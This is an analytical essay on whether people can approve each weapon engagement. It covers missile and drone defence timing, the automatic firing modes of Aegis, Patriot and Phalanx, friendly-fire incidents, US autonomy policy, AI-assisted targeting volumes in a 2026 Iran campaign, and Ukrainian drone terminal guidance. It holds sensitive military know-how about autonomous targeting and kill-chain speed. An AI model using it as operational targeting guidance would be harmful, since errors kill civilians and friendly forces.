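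Those seconds are only part of the missile's flight. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who then commanded US naval forces in the region, said a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile travels at about 3,000 miles an hour, in an interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*. The interviewer said some of these missiles have a range of up to about 300 miles. At a constant speed, such a missile would take six minutes from its maximum range and 72 seconds from 60 miles. Before anyone can decide, the crew has to detect the missile and work out whether it is heading for their ship, a merchant vessel or empty water. The interceptor then has to reach the missile in the time that remains.

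Even so, the accounts describe captains and their trained crews approving interceptions within seconds and shooting the missiles down, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that the window is too short for human approval. They could decide that quickly because the question was narrow. The Carney's crew first had to establish whether a missile was inbound, which a radar track can show, and they did not have to find out whether civilians were inside the target.

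The Red Sea fighting offers less support for the volume claim. In one engagement the Carney dealt with twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, an average of one object every 43 minutes. Some will have arrived close together, but a watch team can easily handle a few at once.

On 30 January 2024 a cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship shot it down. Earlier interceptions had taken place at eight miles or more, officials told CNN (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, Style Magazine, 2024). A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers eight miles in 43 seconds and one mile in just over five. The Gravely's last defence was the Phalanx, an automated gun that no American ship had needed in the campaign until then. A person can order the Phalanx to fire, but with five seconds left it makes sense to have given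 the order beforehand.

### What the automatic modes do, and what people decide beforehand

The Phalanx goes through a short cycle. Its search radar sweeps the sky, and its computer discards any contact that is moving away, flying too slowly or too fast, or on a course that would miss the ship. The computer passes any remaining contact to a second radar, which turns the gun towards it. The gun opens fire at a range of about a mile. The radar tracks both the target and the stream of shells, and the computer corrects the aim to close the gap between them until the target breaks up. The system then goes back to searching.

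People choose the Phalanx's speed limits, block the directions where it would hit its own ship, and decide when to switch it to automatic. The Phalanx cannot query an aircraft's transponder to learn whether the aircraft is friendly, so whoever switches it to automatic is judging that nothing friendly is about to fly at the ship the way a missile would.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a far larger area with long-range missiles, so its crews need finer rules. Its radar keeps a track on each object, recording its speed, height, course and any transponder reply. The crew write if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. One might cover any object that approaches from a given direction, below a given height and above a given speed, without a friendly reply. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the shot and a person fires it. In Auto-Special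 mode, the ship fires at any track that meets the rule unless someone stops it.

The Cove explains that crews settle these rules before they deploy, and that a ship in the crowded Persian Gulf will use different ones from a ship far out in the Pacific. Crews watch the system in its automatic mode and will intervene if it seems to malfunction, but they know they may be too late to stop a shot, so they concentrate on getting the rules right beforehand.

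The computer in the Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, uses an object's speed, height and path to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It then ranks the threats and calculates when to launch. In semi-automatic mode, an operator in the control van has to press a button for each engagement. In automatic mode, the battery launches unless the operator stops it. Officers decide beforehand which places to defend, which corridors friendly aircraft will use, and what counts as each kind of threat. Operators can quickly return both Patriot and Aegis to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace, as Work notes in his paper for CNAS.

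An automatic mode is safer when harmless objects are unlikely to meet its criteria for firing. In wartime, very few harmless objects fly over open ocean towards a destroyer at 900 metres per second, five metres above the waves. A mode that fires at any aircraft descending towards the battery without returning a friendly identification signal is much less safe, because harmless aircraft are more likely to meet those criteria.

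### How large the salvos are, and who fires back

Recent salvos have been far larger than anything the Carney faced. By the Israeli military's count, Iran launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel on the night of 13 April 2024, and about 180 ballistic missiles on 1 October that year. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel counted roughly 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones. Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian drones and decoys and 13 missiles on the night of 6 September 2025, a record at the time, and said its defences had brought down or jammed 747 of the drones. In March 2026, Iran used aircraft, missiles and drones against Kuwait in the same attack.

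A national total does not show how many objects reached one crew at once. If 810 drones arrive evenly over ten hours, the whole country faces 81 an hour. But if 40 of them converge on one city and ten crews split them evenly, with ten minutes to engage them, each crew has four drones and two and a half minutes for each. That is demanding, but it doesn't rule out a decision on each drone. If all 40 fly at one power station defended by two crews, each crew has 30 seconds per drone in the same ten minutes.

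The drones launched from Iran in April 2024 had to fly more than 1,000 km, which takes over five hours at 51 metres per second. American, British, Jordanian and Israeli fighter pilots used that time to shoot down many of them before they reached Israel. A ballistic missile covers the same distance in about twelve minutes. If 180 missiles arrive evenly over half an hour, the defenders face a new one every ten seconds. The claim that there are too many targets for a human to approve each interception is most plausible in this case. Software already does much of the sorting. Israeli batteries compute where each missile or rocket will land and can ignore those heading for open ground.

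Armed forces publish the number of interceptions far more readily than whether a battery's crew approved each shot or only supervised. In the Red Sea, according to the accounts, ships' captains and their crews decided whether to fire. Over Israel in April 2024, many of the people firing were pilots, and in Ukraine soldiers with machine guns on trucks shoot at many of the drones. Governments have said much less about the Patriot and Arrow batteries that engage ballistic missiles, and it remains unclear how often their crews approved each shot. Large salvos therefore do not show that defenders gave up approval, or that those who kept it did worse.

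The cost and limited supply of missiles give a commander another reason to want a person choosing the weapon. By early 2024 the Navy had fired about 100 Standard missiles in the Red Sea at up to $4 million each, some of them at drones that cost about $10,000. A ship has fewer than a hundred launch cells for such missiles and cannot easily reload them at sea. The crew usually has time to use a gun against a propeller drone instead. But stopping a cheap drone can still be worth an expensive missile. The captain of the destroyer Mason, Commander Justin Smith, said that it was about more than money, and a destroyer has some 300 people aboard.

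### Shooting down the wrong aircraft

Firing sooner helps a defence stop a missile before it hits the ship, but it tends to raise the risk of killing friendly forces, as the Patriot's record in the 2003 Iraq war shows.

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base, killing its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A day later an American F-16 pilot, warned that a Patriot radar had locked on to him, fired at that radar's battery before it could fire at him. On 2 April the operators of another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

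A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria for that class were too broad, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery also had poor communications with the wider network, which might have corrected the error. The crew believed a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

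The Tornado's crew therefore died in an engagement that people had approved. The approval added little protection, because the operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and nothing in the van contradicted it. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about the Patriot. The system was largely automatic and crews learned to trust its software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Misjudging just one flight in 20,000 would have meant firing at two friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

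People who want more automation cite the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, and not an automatic mode, decided to fire, about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of a possible threat. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. Fogarty thought that stress and fixation on the task might have led the crew to unconsciously distort what their screens showed.

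Work blames cognitive overload among the commanders, who faced gunboats and a suspected aircraft at once, and argues that software which fused the data better might have prevented the shooting. The record supports him, since the crew reached the wrong answer even though the machine had the right one. But such software would have given Rogers a better picture and still left the decision to him. Someone who wants to slow the process down can point out that Rogers had more than twice as long to decide as a subsonic sea-skimmer would have given him, and that he had helped create the emergency by following gunboats into Iranian waters. Auto-Special would have spared the airliner only if someone had written a rule to do so. A rule to hold fire on aircraft sending civilian codes would have worked that morning, though an attacker could learn to send the code.

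Such mistakes continue. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators survived. On 2 March 2026, a day after the drone struck Port Shuaiba, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, as Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026) reports. All six crew members ejected safely. Early reports suggested a missile battery was responsible, but the Wall Street Journal's sources said the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, according to Newsbomb's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. The findings they described were preliminary, and Reuters could not confirm them.

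Neither people nor machines have performed well enough in these cases to settle which should fire. Repeatedly, friendly or civilian aircraft shared the sky with real threats, and whoever was firing expected an attack. An automatic mode is safest when only missiles are in the sky, which commanders can arrange only some of the time.

### The exemption in American policy

American policy allows for automatic defence. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, normally requires three senior Pentagon officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it before it enters service. It waives this review for weapons that an operator supervises, that engage only "materiel targets", and whose purpose is local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations or vehicles with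 people in them.

The exemption removes only one layer of review. A weapon that qualifies must still go through testing, comply with the law of war, and allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under the directive, the senior officials may also approve a weapon that falls outside the exemption, so the exemption doesn't set the limit of what the Pentagon allows machines to do.

The clause also covers more than it used to. The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered the defence of manned installations and platforms, and it expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 text refers to materiel targets instead, and it allows networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the place it protects. It also waives the review for supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier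 to develop an armed robot dog. The extension weakens the reason for having an exemption, because a few seconds' delay could endanger the people in a barracks but would put only the vehicle at risk if it is empty.

The word "materiel" also poses a problem, because a crewed aircraft is equipment with people inside. Both the Tornado and Flight 655 would look like materiel on a radar screen. An enemy can also exploit the rule. The directive lists spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes.

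This text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days, to update it, but no revised version appears to have been published by early December. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command, but it gives no instruction about the defensive exemption. In a letter to the defense secretary on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident in order to get the host country to close its bases to American forces. The losses over Kuwait show that friendly fire is a real risk, although nothing so far suggests that an autonomous weapon caused them.

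A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 aims to speed up approvals to buy, connect and field counter-drone weapons. It asks for legal reviews within ten days and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It does not change the existing rules on operational use. A base can lack drone defences because the paperwork took a year, and faster decisions by operators would not fix that.

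### Why the case for interception does not extend to attack

The defensive case does not extend to stationary targets. Speed is in the denominator of the formula for the window, so *W* grows without limit as *v* approaches zero, and a building's speed is zero. An attack on a building can still have a deadline, because a commander inside may leave at noon, but that deadline depends on what people might do, and somebody has to judge how likely that is. Attackers may have only a few minutes to strike a mobile missile launcher before it drives away. Proponents would have to show case by case that such windows are short, and the speed of an anti-ship missile is not evidence that they are.

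An incoming missile's course also shows its purpose. Emil Michael relied on this when he told a podcast, SecurityWeek reports, that autonomous missile defence would carry little risk, since it would operate in space and aim only at something "that's trying to get you". A van's speed and heading don't show whether its driver is a fighter or has his children with him. If a battery fires at an empty drone by mistake, it wastes a missile and may scatter debris on people below, while a mistaken attack on the van kills the people in it.

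Murray drew the same line, limiting his question about swarms to unmanned objects. In *A Debate's Brewing Over Allowing AI To Destroy Drone Swarms*, he told Osborn that a decision involving another human life was "clearly in the human domain". Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's requirements for defence against drones, said a system facing hundreds or thousands of them could either quickly offer firing solutions to an operator or act within set parameters. So even against large numbers of unmanned targets, he did not treat full automation as the only option.

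An approver needs to know whether a target is already on its way and whether people are in or near it. The word "defensive" is too loose to make these distinctions, because almost any attack can be called defence against something the enemy might do later. The Cove contributor asks why a missile that counts as defensive when it destroys an aircraft 100 miles from the ship becomes offensive when it destroys the same aircraft at its home airfield. This is a fair objection to the labels, since the aircraft is equally dangerous in both places. But on the ground the aircraft is not closing on anyone, so there is less time pressure, and there are mechanics and perhaps a neighbouring village around it.

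Pentagon officials used missile defence as an example in their dispute with Anthropic. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025 Michael asked Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, whether Anthropic would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft of the contract had allowed missile defence. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official describes a similar exchange, but about an intercontinental ballistic missile and at a meeting in January. All these accounts come from one side or the other, and none establishes what Amodei said.

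The 90 seconds in Michael's version are the time a weapon in orbit would have to intercept the missile, according to the account he gave Pirate Wires. A missile fired from China at the United States would be in the air for around half an hour. He is probably right that such an orbital weapon would need automation, and by his own account Anthropic was amenable on that point. The two sides still disagreed about fully autonomous weapons in general. The company said today's AI was not reliable enough to run them, and a shorter engagement window does not make it more reliable.

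## Do AI targeting systems nominate more targets than people can approve?

Most targets on land are not incoming missiles or drones, so the case against requiring human approval for each engagement there rests mainly on the number of targets. Software can pick possible targets out of satellite and drone images far faster than analysts can, and the worry is that the officers who must approve or reject them will never catch up. American forces used such software in a large war in 2026, so some real numbers are now available to test this claim.

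### Which steps the Army's programmes shortened

General Murray's "tens of seconds" came from Project Convergence, the Army's 2020 trials in the Arizona desert. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one shot. Satellites sent images of the ground to a station in Washington State, where a program called Prometheus combined the data and picked out targets, which then appeared on a digital map. A second program, FIRESTORM, compared the terrain, available weapons and other threats, and recommended a long-range cannon. Operators approved the recommendation, and the cannon fired at a target 40 km away. Army officials said the time from collecting the data to ordering a weapon to fire had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the quality of the network.

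Prometheus sped up detection, FIRESTORM sped up the matching of weapons to targets, and the network sped up communication. FIRESTORM also checked that two units were not about to fire at the same target, which otherwise took a phone call. According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War*, coordinates no longer had to go through higher headquarters before reaching a weapon. If someone at headquarters had been checking the coordinates rather than only relaying them, the Army removed a check along with the delay.

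Brigadier General Ross Coffman told reporters that a person still gave approval: "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target." The decision was easy because the shooting took place on the Army's own test range. Taking another 20 seconds to decide would also have mattered little, because a shell takes well over a minute to fly 40 km. Murray himself spoke of "very immature technologies" in Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, and Roque (2020), who watched the demonstration for the defence publisher Janes, reported multiple misfires.

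A more lasting programme began alongside these trials in 2020, when the XVIII Airborne Corps, which the Army keeps ready for rapid deployment, started a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first was a tabletop exercise in the basement of its headquarters, according to the Pentagon. The corps used the exercises to develop the Maven Smart System. The corps's deputy commander said in a speech covered by MeriTalk (2024) that the original aim was to find possible targets in images of a broad area and send them digitally to a unit that could fire.

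Kahn and colleagues take their comparison of 20 people using Maven with the 2,000 in the Iraq war's targeting cell from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). The Iraq cell was reputed to be the most efficient in American history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched an exercise in June 2023. She doesn't explain how the corps measured performance, and she deliberately left out operational details. The comparison may therefore measure how many targets each cell processed without measuring how many were correct.

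Much of the saving comes from gathering data faster. Before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it, according to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes him, along with a Pentagon official who recalled staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. If software took over all the gathering, an analyst could handle 33 times as many targets and still think about each for as long as before. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. That is possible given Cukor's figures, but CSIS infers it from features of the software, such as a screen on which people validate the AI's labels, and doesn't measure how well they do so.

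The people who approve strikes gain less from this. Maven sends a strike request up the chain of command electronically and shows the approver the map, the nearby forces and the civilian population in one place, but someone still has to weigh each case. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, and a person has to spend time rejecting whatever such an algorithm wrongly flags.

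Probasco also reports that army leaders' goal for Maven is for firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. These include decisions to dismiss targets, so the goal doesn't amount to 1,000 strikes an hour. The goal also doesn't specify how many people would make the decisions. Twenty approvers would have 72 seconds for each one. But a cell of 20 includes analysts and weapons specialists, and if only two of its members can authorise a strike, they would have 7.2 seconds for each decision, 2.2 seconds more than the minimum that ARI proposes. Fifty approvers spread across the units of a corps would have three minutes.

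### Why fast planning is not fast approval

The Air Force has tested software for another step, planning how to carry out an attack. In a series of experiments called DASH, military staff and software tools worked on the same problems and proposed courses of action, meaning combinations of aircraft, weapons, routes and timing. In the second experiment, in 2025, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025), which makes the software about 400 times faster per plan. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, although the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says it was about as accurate as the human teams.

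The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025 with American, British and Canadian personnel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's original report, says the software was up to 90 per cent faster than people and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Some accounts swap the software's two figures, reporting that it was 97 per cent faster and that 90 per cent of its plans were acceptable.

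That comparison favours the software, because it sets the best of several tools against typical people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the company behind the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written briefing into a form its algorithm could use. The human participants had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work with unfamiliar data on problems outside their normal training, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Even so, 48 per cent is a poor result for the people, and in a real war tired staff may also face problems they have never practised.

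Neither experiment measured approval. In the second, the software planned strikes on a set of targets it was given, so somebody had already decided that they were targets. A plan can be tactically valid because the bomber has enough fuel and jamming covers its route, even if the target is a clinic. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the framework Ohlund's team uses, and he says people keep the final decision.

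Faster planning could give approvers more time. If a plan takes one minute instead of 19, a staff that attacks no more targets than before gains 18 minutes for the review. But the software also gives them far more to read. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who gave each solution 30 seconds would need two and a half hours for a single problem. In practice he will read only the few that the software ranks highest and so depend on its ranking, which is the trap Talbert describes. He may also be poor at spotting bad plans, if people like him produce viable ones less than half the time.

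### The Iran campaign in numbers

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. CSIS says American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. It says this was ten times what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier figure. American forces may have struck fewer targets than CSIS says, since Small Wars Journal attributes the first day's total to American and Israeli forces together. Airwars reports that the Israeli military claimed 500 targets in a single day.

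Later totals come from the US military. Admiral Brad Cooper, by then head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), reported nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours, a figure CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* uses to estimate the war's cost. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* puts the total at more than 5,000 after about ten days. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* estimates that the pace then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. By 6 April, the thirty-eighth day, the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Dividing the time elapsed by the number of targets gives the following upper limits on the time for each decision.

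| Period | Targets struck | Targets per day | Time per target, 20 approvers on duty | Time per target, 2 approvers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 | 29 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| First 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | 480 | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
| First 10 days | over 5,000 | 500 | 58 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| After day 10 | – | 300–500 | 58–96 minutes | 5.8–9.6 minutes |
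| All 38 days | over 13,000 | 342 | 84 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

With 20 approvers on duty, a small number for a command that runs a war, each would have had about half an hour per target on the campaign's busiest day and well over an hour on an average day. The claim that there were too many targets for people to approve is true of the whole campaign only if very few people could approve strikes, and a commander can change that number.

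The times in the table may be too long, because approvers also spend time on targets they refuse, and the totals leave those out. If they refused as many as they approved, the times would halve. The times could also be too short, because CENTCOM may count each aim point as a target. Cooper's nearly 2,000 targets took "more than 2,000 munitions", apparently not much more than one each. American forces used around 1.5 per target in the first month of the 2003 Iraq war. If ten of the targets were buildings on one missile base, a single decision may have covered them all.

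Averages also don't separate planned targets from unplanned ones. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic, or unplanned, targets, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. That is about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. If three approvers split these targets and spent 20 minutes on each, they would be busy about half the time.

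But mobile launchers do not appear at even intervals. Suppose 20 of them come out at once and drive off after ten minutes. Three approvers who cut each review to five minutes could decide on only six before the rest left. The volume claim can therefore be true during a ten-minute surge even if it is false for the campaign as a whole. The Pentagon has not published a log of when each target appeared and how long it stayed, which would be needed to tell how often such surges occurred in Iran.

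It is not known how many of the other 9,000 or so targets planners had chosen before the war. Caine did not say that all of them were, and staffs keep adding targets to the deliberate list during a campaign. For any target on the list before 28 February, however, the time available for approval was not limited to the 24 hours in the table. Five approvers working eight-hour days for a month have 1,200 hours in total, or 72 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. They would still have to check shortly before each strike that nothing had changed, and that check is the most likely to be done badly when 1,000 strikes fall on one day.

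### Who approved the strikes

Officials have said little about this. President Trump ordered the operation, Defense Secretary Hegseth told reporters two days later (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). When the United States bombed the area around the Strait of Hormuz in July, officials brought Trump a plan for that day's strikes and he told them to hold fire, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). An order for a campaign or a day's strikes approves targets as a batch at most, and somebody below the president must have approved the individual targets.

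Some evidence suggests that people reviewed targets carefully when they had time. While Trump was considering whether to resume the war in the spring, Pentagon officials said military lawyers had examined hundreds of largely civilian targets and approved only those with clear ties to the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, apparently rejecting some, according to Oman Observer's *As Trump weighs return to conflict in Iran*. But this was a review of sensitive targets during a pause in the bombing, so it doesn't show how nominations were handled in the first days of the war.

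The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people could approve or refuse a strike, how long they took, or how many of Maven's nominations they turned down. The table above therefore shows how much time a given staff would have had, which may be very different from the time people actually spent. Later operations are even more secret. In November 2026, NBC News reported that American forces were striking Iran almost daily and not acknowledging most of the strikes, according to World Israel News' *US, Iran striking each other on a daily basis* (2026).

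### What ran out first

If approval had been the bottleneck, aircraft and bombs would have gone unused while nominated targets waited for review. Published accounts of the war describe other shortages.

Daily Herald's *'Iran cannot outlast us'* reports that, less than a week into the war, the Pentagon was quickly using up its precision weapons, according to people familiar with the matter. CSIS thinks CENTCOM slowed down after the opening strikes partly to save its long-range missiles, the Tomahawk and the JASSM, which cost around $3.5 million each. The pace picked up again between the seventh and tenth days, once damage to Iran's air defences let aircraft fly in with guided bombs that cost less than $100,000. Switching to cheaper bombs does not speed up human review, so the faster pace is evidence that approvers had not been holding the campaign back.

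American ships had emptied about half the available launchers in the region by the time they had fired 850 Tomahawks, and crews cannot reload those launchers at sea, according to CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired*. After seven weeks, the Pentagon had used about $24 billion worth of major munitions, including at least 45 per cent of its Precision Strike Missiles, according to a CSIS analysis cited in Rogelberg's *military may have already used up half of its most expensive missiles* (2026). Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) lists Patriot and THAAD interceptors among the depleted stocks. A shortage of interceptors also limits an offensive, and Caine warned Trump privately that it could leave American forces and their allies exposed.

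The need to maintain aircraft and rest crews also limits the pace of operations. CSIS attributes the steady pace after the tenth day to this need and to the rate at which planners could add targets.

The number of worthwhile targets also shrank. On 11 March Trump told Axios (2026) there was "practically nothing left" to target. American forces then struck nearly 8,000 more targets in under four weeks, so he can't have meant it literally. In early April an analyst told Politico that the military could keep working through "a list of targets of ever decreasing significance", according to Ukranews' *US running out of targets in Iran*. By May, most of the remaining targets were difficult to strike. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026) describes underground sites and scattered mobile launchers that would be much harder to find, track and destroy than the earlier targets.

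In July Cooper advised the White House to stop bombing, and Axios reports that he called the target list for the two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz "mostly exhausted". But he also said that 20 per cent of the targets designated for Epic Fury remained, and he suggested a return to major combat if the president wanted to finish them.

However, a target list can also run empty because too few people are available to check nominations. Army Recognition's *U.S. sustains 500 daily air strikes on Iran as campaign shifts* points out that a staff has to identify and verify each new target before adding it to the plan. If nominations had piled up at verification, commanders would have seen what looked like a shortage of targets. A count of nominations awaiting review would show whether this happened, but none is public. Still, officials complained about missiles, interceptors and the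 value of the remaining targets, and none has publicly blamed a backlog of approvals. The Pentagon would have had good reason to mention a backlog, because it wanted faster kill chains.

### Would a war with China or Russia be different?

Proponents can reply that Iran was too weak an opponent to test the claim. Its air defences collapsed within days, and many of the targets there were buildings. Murray made a version of this argument in a 2020 CNAS webcast. Breaking Defense reports him saying that taking tens of minutes to hit a target was probably fine in Iraq but would not be against Russia or China. Their forces have far more launchers, ships and command vehicles, many of which can move before a slow attacker fires. He did not say how many targets such a war would bring, and there appears to be no public estimate.

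The nearest substitute is the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Around the clock, that would be 24,000 decisions a day, nearly twice the number of targets American forces struck in Iran in 38 days. If each decision took half an hour, the Army would need 500 approvers on duty at all times, or 1,500 people in three shifts. The Iraq targeting cell of 2003 was larger, with more than 2,000 people, though presumably few of them had the authority to approve a strike.

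Half an hour is no use if the target leaves after ten minutes. With five-minute reviews, about 100 approvers could keep up with 1,000 targets an hour without long queues. An army could keep 100 approvers on duty at once, particularly if software had freed most of its analysts from gathering data. Five minutes may be enough to review a missile launcher in open country, but it is much less likely to be enough for a vehicle parked in a town.

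It's also doubtful that an approver would receive so many nominations. Murray warned that a capable enemy would jam and hack the network, leaving "restricted bandwidth" between sensors and headquarters. Fewer images would then reach the software, and fewer requests would reach the approver. The mobile launchers still on the American list in May were hard to find, and a stronger enemy would hide its launchers better.

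Weapons would run out sooner too. CSIS puts the American stock of Tomahawks in the low 3,000s, with 110 more due in the 2026 financial year. At 1,000 decisions an hour and one Tomahawk per decision, the stock would last a little over three hours. Artillery shells and guided bombs would last longer, but guns must be within range and aircraft must survive enemy air defences. Only a cheap, plentiful weapon that can reach its target without a pilot could keep up such a rate for weeks, and small attack drones come closest.

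## Have attack drones outgrown one-by-one approval?

Ukraine has small attack drones, the cheap, plentiful weapon that the American campaign in Iran lacked. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in June 2026 that drones accounted for over 90 per cent of Russian losses (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*). If sheer numbers make it impossible for a person to decide on each target, Ukrainian drone crews should have run into the problem first.

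### Who picks the target, and who steers

The standard weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying a camera and explosives. Its pilot watches the camera feed and steers the drone into the target by hand. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, explains that this is hard partly because the signal can lag by two or three seconds. In that time, a lorry doing 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. Russian units also carry jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect, so the pilot often loses the drone just before impact. Pilots told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPVs have a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent.

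*Terminal guidance* takes over the steering for this last stretch. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot flies to the area, looks for a target, checks it on an enlarged picture and locks on once he has confirmed it. Software in the drone then tracks the object and flies into it, with or without a radio link. If the link holds, the pilot can still adjust the aim, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank.

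A rival module, the TFL-1, guides the drone over the final 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. At an assumed 25 metres per second, that takes 16 to 20 seconds. The pilot has still approved that target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, found that drones with machine learning needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets.

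The longer the lock-on range, the more time passes between the pilot's approval and the strike. According to CSIS, software recognises targets from about 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. A drone that locks on at 2 km flies for another 80 seconds, long enough for a crew to climb out and surrender or for a civilian car to pull up alongside. If the enemy has jammed the signal, the pilot cannot call the drone off. Recognition software can also start to influence the choice of target. One kit, called ZIR, distinguishes infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian cars, but it cannot identify who is driving a minivan.

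On long-range missions, the operator may not choose the target. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that analysts he doesn't know send him a 15-to-20-page plan. This is deliberate targeting, and nobody has to rush when choosing a refinery.

### Thousands of hits a day

Ukraine officially counted 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results*. That is 2,246 a day, or one every 38 seconds. The ministry's monthly count then rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). October's total is about 8,300 hits a day, roughly 24 times the average rate of American strikes in Iran and eight times the rate on that campaign's first day.

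The two counts measure different things. Nearly 240,000 of the 2025 hits were soldiers killed or critically wounded, whereas a target in an air campaign is often a building. The Ukrainian total also includes 32,000 drones. The categories in the ministry's announcement, which also include light and heavy vehicles, add up to only about 363,000, leaving more than half the hits unexplained. The counts are therefore a poor guide to which campaign did more damage. They are more useful for comparing how many times somebody had to decide to attack, since killing one soldier needs approval as much as bombing a depot does.

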